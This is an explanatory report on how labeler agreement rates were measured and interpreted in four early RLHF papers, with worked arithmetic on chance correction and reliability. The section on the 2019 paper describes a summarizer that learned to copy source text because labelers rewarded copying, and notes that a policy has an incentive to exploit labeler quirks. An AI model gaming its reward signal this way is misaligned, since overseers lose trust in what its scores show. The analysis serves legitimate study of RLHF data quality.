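# Labeler agreement figures in early RLHF papers and what they established

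## What did the labelers do, and what is an agreement rate?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its outputs. A company hires labelers, who look at two or more outputs for the same input and pick the one they prefer. The company trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic turned this into a standard method in four papers between 2019 and 2022. All four papers report how often labelers agreed with one another or with the researchers, with figures from 38 to 77 percent. Whether such a figure measures the quality of the labels depends on what the labelers did and on what the number counts.

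In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had labelers judge continuations of a story excerpt, for positive sentiment or for vivid physical description, and summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, worked only on summarization and trained on Reddit posts. The two 2022 papers were about general assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT to carry out the requests that customers sent to the company's models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues did something similar for a chat assistant at Anthropic.

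### From a pick to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model, usually called the policy, that already writes passable text, and then proceeds in three steps. In the 2020 summarization work, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy to imitate the summaries Reddit users write under their own posts.

The first step was to collect comparisons, in which a labeler picks the best of two or more outputs for the same input. Stiennon and colleagues sampled several summaries of each Reddit post, from the current policy, its starting version, the user who wrote the post and various baselines, and sent pairs of them to labelers. Their released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Ziegler's labelers chose the best of four outputs. Ouyang's ranked four to nine outputs at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Bai's labelers held a live conversation with the model and chose between two replies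 at every turn.

**Step 2: train a reward model.** The reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model) takes an input and an output and returns a single number, r. For a pair of outputs A and B, the gap between the two numbers gives a predicted probability:

P(labeler picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the model gives A a 50 percent chance of being picked. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to whatever the labeler picked.

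**Step 3 trains the policy.** The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards outputs that score higher. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point, where the scores are more likely to be meaningful. Stiennon and colleagues ran this step for a million summaries. No person judged those summaries during training; the reward model scored them using what it had learned from about 65,000 human choices.

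The labels are this procedure's only source of information about whether a summary is good. If every labeler had always picked the shorter summary, the same three steps would have produced a model that writes short summaries, and every training statistic would still have looked normal.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 labelers would pick A over B. The reward model's best prediction is then 70 percent, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85 in favour of A. If the 30 dissenters made mistakes, the gap is smaller than it should be but still favours the better output. If A is the worse output and the 70 share a habit that makes them pick it, the gap favours the worse output, and more labels from the same people will only reinforce the error. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the labelers, writing that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific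 group of people", mostly their own labelers and researchers.

### One comparison, from start to finish

Stiennon and colleagues illustrate their task with a post from a Reddit dating advice forum. A 20-year-old man has his first date ever the next day. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He met the new girl at a festival a few days ago, and they are going to cycle for half an hour to the beach, where the weather will be sunny but not good enough for swimming. He is nervous and excited, and asks what to bring and do.

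The paper prints three summaries of this post:

- The poster's own summary, which serves as the reference, calls it a first date after three years in a relationship, mentions the beach, says he is "terrified", and asks what to bring and what to do.
- The imitation model, which had learned only to copy human summaries, mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and the beach, and asks the same questions.
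- The RLHF model mentions his first ever date, tomorrow, and the cycling, asks for tips, adds that he is a bit nervous and excited, and says thanks.

The labeler first reads the summaries without the post and writes down what each one seems to mean, since ambiguities are easier to notice before knowing the story. For example, the poster's own summary could suggest that he is dating again after a long relationship, but the post describes his first date ever. The labeler then reads the post and marks on a nine-point scale which of two summaries is better and how confident they are in that judgment.

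The written instructions list six things to consider: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The ones nearer the top generally count for more, but there is no fixed rule for trading them off. The imitation model's summary leaves out that the poster has never been on a date and that he is nervous, which is arguably why he is posting. The RLHF model's summary includes both, but it never mentions the girl and it uses a word on "Thanks!". The RLHF summary is probably better on essence, and the other on concision. The paper doesn't report which one a labeler preferred, and two careful people could plausibly choose differently.

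In another case the paper records the votes. A woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, and having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B says only that she thinks she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. In a note, the researchers call A inaccurate, because she never explicitly says she has doubts about trying on dresses, and B accurate but too narrow to convey the post. They picked this example because it was hard, so it does not show how a typical comparison went.

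### Counting agreement

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people pick the same output. These papers report three versions, which differ in who the two people are.

- **Labeler-labeler agreement** is the rate between two hired labelers. It shows how much a label depends on who happened to get the task.
- **Labeler-researcher agreement** is the rate between a hired labeler and an author of the paper. It shows how far the labelers picked up what the authors were after.
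- **Researcher-researcher agreement** is the rate between two authors. It gives a rough idea of how much agreement the task allows, since the authors presumably understand their own task as well as anyone does.

All three need two people to judge the same comparison, which was uncommon in these projects. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, but drew 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions from a shared pool so that they could measure agreement. The rate also depends on which comparisons count. The same researchers dropped every comparison on which either person was indifferent, which probably raises the rate, because those are the close calls. When more than two people judge one comparison, the rate is usually the share of pairs of people who agree. The seven labelers of the wedding post form 21 pairs, of which 9 agree (6 among the four who chose A and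 3 among the three who chose B), so the rate on that item is 43 percent.

Two labelers will sometimes agree by chance. If they choose between A and B by tossing a coin, four combinations are equally likely (AA, AB, BA, BB) and the picks match in two of them, so they agree 50 percent of the time. With four options, random picks match in four of sixteen combinations, or 25 percent of the time. In general, the chance rate is one divided by the number of options. Agreement figures from Ziegler's best-of-four task therefore can't be compared with figures from two-option tasks without adjusting for this difference.

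The standard adjustment is a chance-corrected score. If a is the agreement rate and c is the rate that chance alone would give, the score is

(a − c) / (1 − c)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is how much it did. Agreement at the chance rate scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of such measures, Artstein and Poesio give the example of two people who sort 100 utterances into two categories and agree on 70 of them: (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. If two people instead choose the best of four outputs, chance agreement is 25 percent, so they get the same score with a raw agreement rate 15 points lower: (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.4.

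Setting c to 50 or 25 percent assumes that no option is favoured in advance, which is badly wrong when one answer is much more common than the others. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, gives an example of two psychiatrists who each classify 995 of 1,000 patients as normal and 5 as paranoid. They agree on 990 patients, or 99 percent, but never on a paranoid one. Chance agreement is also about 99 percent because they classify so few patients as paranoid, and the corrected score is slightly below zero.

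Comparisons of model outputs have less of this problem because "option A" is only a position on the screen. If the order is random, there is little reason for A to be right more often than B. A mild habit of clicking the same side would not matter much either. If both labelers pick A 60 percent of the time regardless of content, chance agreement rises from 50 to 52 percent. A habit tied to content can matter much more. Two labelers who always pick the longer summary without reading the post will agree on every comparison. Their corrected score will be 1, and no formula based only on their picks can distinguish them from two excellent judges.

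### Reliable labels and accurate labels

A label is reliable if another person would have given the same one, and accurate if it is right by some standard other than the labeler's own choice. Artstein explains the difference with two thermometers. Repeated readings from a mercury thermometer stay within 0.1 degrees of each other, and readings from an infrared one within 0.4, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. Its readings would still be consistently wrong if it were not calibrated properly.

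Agreement rates measure reliability. Artstein and Poesio point out that if people cannot agree, either some of them are wrong or the labeling scheme doesn't suit the material. But they add that two observers may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. Such shared errors need not come from carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a 2026 position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, describes a labeler who takes "helpful" to mean informative when the researchers meant something else. This labeler is perfectly consistent and will score well on any test of consistency, while answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. Several labelers with the same reading would also agree with each other.

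Accuracy has to be measured against a standard, and the choice of standard for this kind of work is not obvious. Ziegler and colleagues say that their comparisons lack "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the outputs are similar. Three possible standards appear across the four papers.

The researchers' own judgment is the most convenient standard for checking labels. Stiennon and colleagues define their goal as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and say they hired labelers because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. By that definition, the rate at which labelers agree with researchers is a direct estimate of label accuracy, and they use it as one. But the researchers also disagree among themselves, so a labeler can agree with one and disagree with another on the same pair. Stiennon and colleagues add that researcher labels are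 probably not the right gold standard for tasks where people may disagree about the right behaviour, and that people from the affected groups should help define what is good.

The user's intent is another candidate, and it is closer to what an assistant is for. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what each user wanted and to skip requests that were too unclear. They acknowledge that the labelers did not write the requests, so the labelers' inferences may differ from what the users intended. In the beach example, the poster wrote one of the three summaries himself, so it reflects his own idea of what mattered. He calls himself terrified in the summary but only "a bit scared" in the post. A labeler who checks the summary against the post could reasonably mark it down for exaggeration, and the poster could just as reasonably answer that he knows how he feels. Agreement between two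 labelers cannot settle this, since neither is the poster.

Checkable facts are the firmest standard where they apply. In the wedding comparison, a majority of the labelers chose summary A, although the text of the post counts against it. They weren't necessarily careless, because the instructions put essence above accuracy. The gap between what labelers prefer and what is true can be wider on factual questions. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness separately from preference. They counted how often a model made things up when its answer should have come entirely from the text it was given, and they tested it on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions. They note that these measures capture only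 a small part of what truthfulness means.

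## What did OpenAI's 2019 paper find about its labelers?

In the first of the four papers, the labelers and the researchers preferred different summaries. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, on 60,000 choices in which a labeler picked the best of four summaries. The labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, but the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. The researchers measured how often they agreed with the labelers only after collecting the data, and only on text from the model before this training.

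### Hiring and filtering the labelers

The labelers worked through Scale AI, a data labeling company. They judged four outputs at a time, which spread the effort of reading a long post over more outputs. The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped this because two good labelers could use the scale differently, scores drifted as the policy's outputs changed, and a simple strategy could pass the quality checks when most scores were 7s and 8s.

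To teach the task, the authors wrote short instructions and labeled about 100 examples themselves. In the sentiment task, labelers picked the most positive and happy continuation of a passage of fiction. In the TL;DR task ("too long; didn't read", which Reddit users write above their own summaries), they picked the best summary of a Reddit post. The instructions described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that includes information that isn't in the post. They did not mention copying.

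Scale handled quality control. It first taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, had them label a large pool of samples from the starting model, and kept the questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these benchmark questions into its freelancers' real work, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, and removed those who did badly. It also occasionally compared answers with a few labels from the authors.

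Using only questions that the trusted labelers agreed on makes careless freelancers easier to spot, because even a careful person will often miss the expected answer on an ambiguous task. Suppose a careful labeler matches the expected answer 46 percent of the time and someone who clicks at random matches it 25 percent of the time. Over 20 questions, the careful labeler will match about 9 and the random clicker about 5, give or take 2 in each case. With clearer questions, it takes fewer to tell them apart. The drawback is that freelancers pass by choosing what the trusted labelers chose. If those labelers have a habit that the authors don't share, the filter will keep the freelancers who have it too.

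The benchmark questions also became easier to recognize during training. At first, every output came from the starting model, so freelancers couldn't tell benchmark questions from real ones. The paper notes that this stopped being true as the policy changed. Freelancers could then, in principle, take care with questions that looked like benchmarks and rush the rest, but the paper doesn't report whether any did.

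The pace of labeling made quality control harder. For the summarization tasks, the team collected labels while the policy was training, sending new outputs to labelers and retraining the reward model from scratch 19 times as choices accumulated. Scale typically had about 30 minutes to return a label, according to OpenAI's 2019 blog post on the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's choices. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a training run had finished.

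### The agreement figures

Throughout data collection, 5 percent of queries went to five different labelers. For the sentiment and TL;DR tasks, Ziegler and colleagues later drew 100 of these queries, using only those whose outputs came from the starting model, and two authors labeled each one. They did not do this for the other two tasks, descriptive writing and summaries of news articles. An appendix gives the agreement rates, and the last two columns here add the chance-corrected scores.

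| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR | Sentiment, corrected | TL;DR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Two labelers | 38±2% | 46±2% | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| An author and a labeler | 44±5% | 38±5% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Two authors | 62±5% | 61±5% | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The authors don't define the margins. One standard error for 100 yes-or-no outcomes at 62 percent is 4.9 points, so ±5 is probably one standard error. A 95 percent interval would be about twice as wide.

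The authors concluded that the labels carried a good deal of information but were worse than their own. Corrected for chance, agreement between authors and labelers was about half the agreement between two authors on sentiment, and a little over a third of it on TL;DR. On TL;DR the labelers also agreed with each other more than with the authors. This could mean that they shared a labeling habit, but given the margins of error, the difference could also be due to chance.

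Agreement was also low among the researchers who wrote the instructions, who picked different outputs from each other about four times in ten. Part of the reason is that the four outputs come from one model and are often similar. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" also notes that each output usually has some fault, so a labeler has to decide whether, say, a missing point is worse than a clumsy sentence. It suggests asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead. Two people may disagree about which problem is the worst and still accept that the other has found a real one, and the higher agreement would make quality control easier.

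The main text of the paper conflicts with this table. It gives the authors' rate of agreement with Scale's labelers as 38 percent on sentiment and 46 percent on TL;DR. In the table, those are the rates between two labelers, and the author-labeler rates are 44 percent on sentiment and 38 percent on TL;DR. The labelers therefore agreed with the authors more on TL;DR than on sentiment according to the main text, but less according to the table. The discrepancy matters because TL;DR is one of the tasks where training went wrong.

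The table is more likely to be right. It has a separate row and margin for each kind of pair, and someone writing the main text could easily have copied from the wrong row. The paper has another mismatch of this kind. According to the introduction, labelers preferred the TL;DR policy trained on fresh outputs to one trained only on starting-model outputs 71 percent of the time, but the results table gives 64 percent. Trusting the table is still a guess, because two swapped row labels would produce the same conflict.

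The second version of the paper still contains the discrepancy, and OpenAI's blog post gives no agreement rates. A recount from the raw labels could settle it. The authors released some of the labels from their main experiments, but they don't say whether their own are among them. The 2023 reproduction by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, doesn't help either. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* covers only the style tasks and aims to match the original learning curves. The engineers also had to substitute other input texts because OpenAI's were partly corrupted or lost.

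Some later readers seem to have missed the appendix. In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) cite the main text's figure of 60 percent agreement between authors. They then propose that researchers label some of the summaries that several labelers had already judged, such as those from the 5 percent of queries with five labelers. Two of the OpenAI authors had already done this for 100 queries.

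### A summarizer that copied

After training, the summarizer did little besides copy, which was a problem even when the copied text made a decent summary. For example, one news article was about Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered plane on a flight around the world. The human-written summary says that the plane is stuck in China and is meant to prove the power of renewable energy. The trained policy's summary, which is decent, consists of text from the article saying that the weather has grounded the plane in China and that an overnight stop in Chongqing has turned into two and a half weeks.

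Ziegler and colleagues report that their trained policy copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on TL;DR and 98 percent on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with human-written summaries. The starting model copied about 4 and 8 percent of its sentences, based on OpenAI's figures for how many were new. The trained policy copied selectively. It took its first three words from the start of the post in 28 percent of TL;DR cases, but almost never when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "so". The starting model also skipped such openings, so the researchers couldn't attribute this to the reward model.

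To compare two systems, the team took 1,024 articles from each dataset, showed three labelers a summary of each article from each system, and recorded which summary the majority preferred. One of the systems was "lead-3", which copies the first three sentences of the input and involves no learning.

| Winner and loser | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy over human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
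| Lead-3 over human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 over trained policy | 55% | 60% |

The authors call the first row worrisome. They wanted to train a good summarizer, and their labelers judged its summaries far better than human-written ones and slightly worse than those from a rule that copies the first three sentences.

They consider two explanations. Copying may simply be the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, and when the starting model copied, it was accurate, so training reinforced the behaviour. There is some support for this in a small check that the authors did themselves. They read 30 summaries per system and dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supports:

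- **Starting model:** 6 of 30 on TL;DR and 6 of 30 on CNN/Daily Mail.
- **Model trained to imitate human summaries:** 8 and 19.
- **Trained policy:** 26 and 29.

The imitation model often swapped names or merged sentences into something false. A labeler who chose the copied text over that was choosing well.

This doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied text to the human-written summaries, which the authors found accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They attribute this to labelers wanting to work fast, since checking whether a summary copies the source is much quicker than checking whether it is true and complete. Labelers would then follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

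The authors infer this from the pattern of votes and report no timings or interviews with labelers that would confirm it. Some labelers may have had a legitimate reason to reject a Reddit user's summary, since people summarizing their own posts sometimes add information that isn't in the post, and the instructions count that against a summary. But this probably doesn't explain a 97 percent win rate for the first three sentences, or most of the news results, where the summary writers had no private story to draw on.

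The same pool of workers provided both the training labels and the evaluation votes, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". The votes show that the policy fits what the labelers reward, but not that the labelers reward what the researchers care about, and the policy has an incentive to exploit any quirk in how the labelers work. In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's follow-up paper, comparing its evaluation to "evaluating on training data", since a model tuned on someone's choices will please that person more than a model that wasn't.

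The authors also routinely labeled outputs themselves during the experiments, because they knew that they would at least try to do the task honestly. They were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing those numbers, which is understandable, since researchers grading their own system have a stake in the result. The only one of their own results they included was the accuracy check on 30 articles. The paper's main comparisons therefore rely on the labelers they trusted less. They printed sample outputs so that readers could decide for themselves.

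### Why the agreement check could not catch it

The 100 queries that the researchers labeled contained only outputs from the starting model, and about 96 percent of the sentences in that model's TL;DR summaries were new. Most of those queries probably included no copied sentences. A labeler who followed the rule "if it copies, select it" would have had to choose on some other basis, and the agreement rate would reflect that basis. The rule began to matter only once the policy was producing many copied sentences, and by then it determined a large share of the labels used to train the reward model.

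Ziegler and colleagues could have checked this. Five percent of queries went to five labelers throughout data collection, so there were also repeated labels on the trained policy's outputs. They don't explain why they left those labels out.

More agreement data from the labelers alone would probably not have raised an alarm. The votes against the human-written TL;DR summaries allow a rough estimate. Suppose that each labeler picks the policy's summary with the same probability p on every article. A majority of three then picks it with probability 3p² − 2p³, which comes to 0.96 when p is about 0.88. Two labelers agree when both pick it or both reject it:

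p² + (1 − p)² = 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79

If labelers favored one answer more strongly on some articles than on others, the rate would be higher still. With two options, 79 percent agreement is a chance-corrected score of 0.58, which is above the authors' 0.49 and 0.48 in the table. The higher score doesn't make the labelers better judges than the authors, because these comparisons were easier than choosing among four similar outputs. It does mean that the labelers were quite consistent in picking what the authors considered the worse summary. An author who always preferred the human-written summary would have agreed with them about 12 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

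The sentiment task fits the same pattern, though two tasks are little evidence. Labelers agreed with each other 38 percent of the time on sentiment, compared with 46 percent on TL;DR. Yet 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a policy whose continuations they preferred to the starting model's 88 percent of the time, and the authors were happy with the result. These votes also came from the same pool of labelers, but a habit of picking cheerful text is close to what the authors had asked for.

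## How did the 2020 summarization paper get 77 percent?

In 2019 the labelers and the researchers had preferred different summaries. For the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues looked for labelers who would judge summaries as the researchers did. They trained people on comparisons they had already judged, kept those who agreed with them often enough, and continued to correct them for the rest of the project. These labelers picked the same summary as a researcher 77 percent of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Both figures come from a single kind of comparison. The appendix has about a dozen other agreement figures, most of them lower.

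### Training people to agree

The researchers first did many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labelers and talked through the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. They recruited this group through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, Lionbridge and Scale. Scale had also supplied the 2019 labelers.

New recruits went through a paid training round in which everyone judged the same summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only the recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, but they don't report either cutoff or how many people failed.

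An entry test like this lets some weak labelers through. If the bar were 70 percent agreement on 30 comparisons, someone who agrees with the researchers 77 percent of the time in the long run would pass almost nine times in ten, but someone who agrees 65 percent of the time would still pass about one time in three. Later checks therefore matter too. The researchers showed labelers questions from the shared pool on which they had disagreed with others. From time to time, the researchers also judged comparisons themselves to see how often each labeler matched them. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, come to office hours or, occasionally, go over a disagreement on a video call. The researchers dismissed the weakest labelers.

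Some of the changes relate directly to the 2019 work, in which Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers saved time by picking whichever summaries copied the post. The new labelers earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they did. They also interpreted the summaries before seeing the post, a step the researchers call the "naive interpretation", so they couldn't start by scanning for copied phrases. The researchers now collected labels in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which gave them time to notice bad labels before a model learned from them.

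This took thousands of hours of labeling and a lot of the researchers' own time. The paper's acknowledgments list 36 labelers by name. If those 36 did all the work, each judged about 1,800 of the 64,832 comparisons, and each person's habits would affect the data much more than in a group of thousands.

The researchers selected and trained labelers for agreement with their own judgments before they measured that agreement. This was reasonable, since they had defined a good summary by those judgments. But it means the 77 percent partly measures how well the training worked, and it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary reader would agree with the researchers. If the researchers had an unusual preference, their feedback would have taught it to the labelers and raised the agreement rate.

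### From nine-point ratings to one percentage

Stiennon and colleagues computed agreement from which summary each person favoured on the nine-point scale, ignoring how confident they were. A labeler who barely prefers A and a researcher who is sure of A count as agreeing. If the labeler barely prefers A and the researcher barely prefers B, they count as disagreeing, although their ratings are closer together than those of the first pair.

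"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" does not report how many comparisons were dropped because someone was indifferent. If one in ten were dropped, deciding those by coin toss would lower the agreement rate from 77 percent to about 74.

The headline figures also cover only pairs in which both summaries came from the smaller of the two main imitation models, which has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers chose this subset because they had labeled more of these pairs themselves than of any other kind. An appendix table that appears to cover the same pairs lists the rates to one more digit, with 77.7±2.1 percent agreement between a labeler and a researcher and 73.4±4.1 percent between two researchers.

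A footnote explains that the margins are one standard error, so the two rates are much closer than they look. The gap is 4.3 points, and the standard error of the gap is about

√(2.1² + 4.1²) ≈ 4.6 points

If labelers' true rate of agreement with researchers equaled researchers' true rate of agreement with each other, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in three. A 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly −5 to +13 points, so labelers may match a researcher somewhat less often than another researcher would, or a good deal more often. Most of the uncertainty comes from the figure for agreement among researchers, whose standard error of 4.1 points is what one would expect from about 115 independent yes-or-no outcomes. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" describes agreement between labelers and researchers in its introduction as "nearly as high as" agreement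 among researchers, while its headline numbers put it higher, and the data are consistent with both.

The same table has a third rate, left out of the main text, which is that two labelers agreed on only 68.6±1.7 percent of these pairs. That makes the 77 percent look strange, because labelers apparently matched researchers more often than either group matched its own members. In the long run this can't happen if all three rates describe the same comparisons and everyone judges independently. For example, if 80 percent of labelers and 84 percent of researchers would pick the better summary on every comparison, two labelers would match 68 percent of the time, two researchers 73 percent, and a labeler and a researcher 70 percent, which is between the other two rates.

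More generally, the mixed rate can exceed 50 percent by no more than the geometric mean of the amounts by which the other two rates exceed it:

√(18.6 × 23.4) ≈ 20.9 points

That puts the ceiling at about 71 percent. The reported rate is almost 7 points higher, or a little over two standard errors. The gap could be chance, but it is probably more likely that the three rates come from different comparisons or different people. For example, the researchers may have labeled easier pairs, or shared more pairs with the better labelers. Either would raise the 77 percent figure without the labelers being any better at the task. The authors don't report which pairs went to whom.

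### The other figures

The other agreement rates are scattered throughout the appendix. Here, the small and large models have 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and rates reported only approximately have no margin.

| Comparisons | Labeler and researcher | Two labelers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summaries from the small imitation model (headline) | 77±2% | 69±2% | 73±4% |
| All the training data | 73±3% | 72% | – |
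| Main evaluation, models against human-written summaries | 73±3% | 73±2% | – |
| Two summaries from the large imitation model | – | 71±3% | – |
| Two summaries from the large RLHF model | – | 60±6% | – |
| Two summaries of a news article | – | 67±4% | – |
| Easiest comparisons | about 85% (best labelers) | – | about 80% |
| Hardest comparisons | about 65% (weakest labelers) | – | about 65% |
| Comparisons the researchers had discussed | – | – | about 95% |

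The 73 percent figure for the training data describes the labels that the reward model learned from, so for most purposes it summarizes the dataset better than the 77 percent. The researchers estimated it by averaging the labelers' agreement rates, giving more weight to people who had done more comparisons.

The range from 65 to 85 percent reflects both the labeler's skill and the difficulty of the comparison. The easiest comparisons were between a summary from an imitation model and the human-written one. The hardest were between two summaries from the same RLHF policy. In both cases, the model generated its summaries with a good deal of randomness.

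*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes two comparisons from the OpenAI data, each with 22 votes, that show how much the agreement rate can vary with difficulty. In the first, someone is planning a road trip across the US. In one summary, they ask whether to revisit childhood memories or go to new places. In the other, they ask for the best route and then much the same thing. The vote was 11 to 11, or 48 percent agreement between pairs of labelers, and better training would probably not have changed it much. In the second comparison, a woman is dating a married man. One summary contains a garbled sentence about what her friends see when they look at her. In the other, he is separated but still lives with his wife, and her friends don't support her. All 22 labelers chose the clearer summary.

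Comparisons also get harder as the policy improves. Two labelers agreed on 71 percent of pairs from the large imitation model and 60 percent of pairs from the large RLHF model. The second figure has a margin of 6 points, so it is weak evidence on its own. The large reward model's accuracy is stronger evidence because it was measured on more data. Its predictions matched labelers on 69.7±1.1 percent of the imitation model's pairs and 62.3±2.1 percent of the RLHF model's pairs. The 77 percent figure therefore describes pairs that are easier to judge than those a company would collect late in training.

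How much this matters for the dataset depends on the mix of comparisons. Adding up the paper's list of sources for its training comparisons shows that about a third paired an imitation model's summary with a human-written one and about 13 percent paired two summaries from the same RLHF policy, so the easy kind outnumbers the hard kind by more than two to one.

The figures 72 and 77 percent each appear twice with different meanings. Labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time in the training data, and they also agreed with researchers 72 percent of the time on a smaller subset where several labelers had judged the same pair. On that subset, replacing the single label with the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. This is a separate result from the headline 77 percent. Gooding and Mansoor conflate the two when they describe the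 majority vote as a way to raise agreement between annotators from 72 to 77 percent. On the headline pairs, a group of at least three labelers matched a researcher 84±3 percent of the time, compared with 73±4 percent for a second researcher. A few labelers together may therefore have predicted a researcher's choice better than another researcher did. The researchers still preferred collecting more comparisons to collecting more labels for each one.

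### Whether the labelers still rewarded copying

The main evaluation is the most important row of the table, because this is where the 2019 project went wrong. Labelers compared the models' summaries, including those of the trained policies, with the human-written ones. In 2019 the researchers had measured agreement only on outputs from the starting model, before training taught it to copy. This time they measured it on the evaluation itself and found 73±3 percent agreement. If the labelers had consistently chosen summaries that the researchers thought worse, the rate would have been well below 50 percent.

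Corrected for chance, agreement between labelers and researchers on Reddit posts rose sharply from 2019 to 2020, while agreement between researchers barely changed. A labeler and a researcher scored 0.17 in 2019, and in 2020 they scored 0.54 on the headline pairs and 0.46 in the main evaluation. Two researchers scored 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 on the headline pairs in 2020. The two tasks differ (best of four against best of two, with ties removed), so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the task doesn't seem to have become much easier for the researchers who designed it.

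The labelers also stopped favouring copied text on Reddit posts. In 2019, they had preferred the first three sentences of a post to the human-written summary 97 percent of the time. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers score summaries from 1 to 7, and report that copying part of the post did poorly. In the three Reddit examples whose scores they print, the first two sentences of the post got overall scores of 3, 1 and 2, and the poster's own summary got 6, 6 and 7. The researchers also measured how much of each summary came word for word from the post. On the headline pairs, labelers chose the summary that copied more 58±1 percent of the time and researchers 62±4 percent, so the labelers did not favour copying more than the people who had trained them. Labelers chose the longer summary 54 percent of the time and researchers 56 percent.

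On CNN/Daily Mail news articles, however, the 2020 labelers again preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, scoring them 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. The first three sentences are about 50 percent longer, but adjusting for length still left them ahead, 5.68 to 5.54. The researchers worried that the labelers were mistaken, so they checked 143 of the comparisons. In 20 of them, a labeler had scored the copied sentences at least 3 points higher. In 13 of those 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. These summaries come from the "highlights" that news sites print for readers who have already seen the headline, but the dataset doesn't include the headlines. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

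This suggests that some of the 2019 votes for copied news text were fair too, though it is hard to tell how many. One weakness of the check is that the researchers read the labelers' explanations before deciding whether the labelers were right, and a sensible explanation can lead readers to a choice they would not have made alone.

We can't tell which change made the labelers agree with the researchers, because the team changed the recruitment, the training, the contact with labelers, the interface, the number of options and the timing between 2019 and 2020, and didn't test a version that left one of them out. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer asked whether anyone had compared collecting labels in batches with collecting them live. Another objected that a close relationship with labelers "cannot be a good contribution". That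 relationship isn't a contribution to machine learning theory, but it was probably a large part of why the labels improved.

### The 95 percent after discussion

Researchers agreed with each other about 95 percent of the time when they "discussed the comparisons with each other". Stiennon and colleagues mention this once, in half a sentence. They don't say how many comparisons there were, what the margin of error was, how they picked the cases, or whether each researcher wrote down a choice before the discussion.

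One possible explanation is that discussion uncovers mistakes. The posts are long, so a researcher can easily miss that a summary attributes something to the wrong person or mentions a doubt the poster never expressed. A colleague can usually settle the disagreement by pointing to the relevant sentence. If discussion raises agreement among researchers from 73 to 95 percent, it settles about four in five disagreements, and on this reading most of them come from such mistakes.

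Hagendorff and Fabi warn against that conclusion. They point to psychological work on how groups reach agreement, starting with Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s, and argue that people's wish to conform can produce agreement without producing better judgments. Sherif asked people in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, but when people gave their estimates together, the estimates moved closer to each other. Two colleagues comparing similar summaries, with no correct answer to check against, are in a somewhat similar position, and one may also be more senior or more stubborn than the other.

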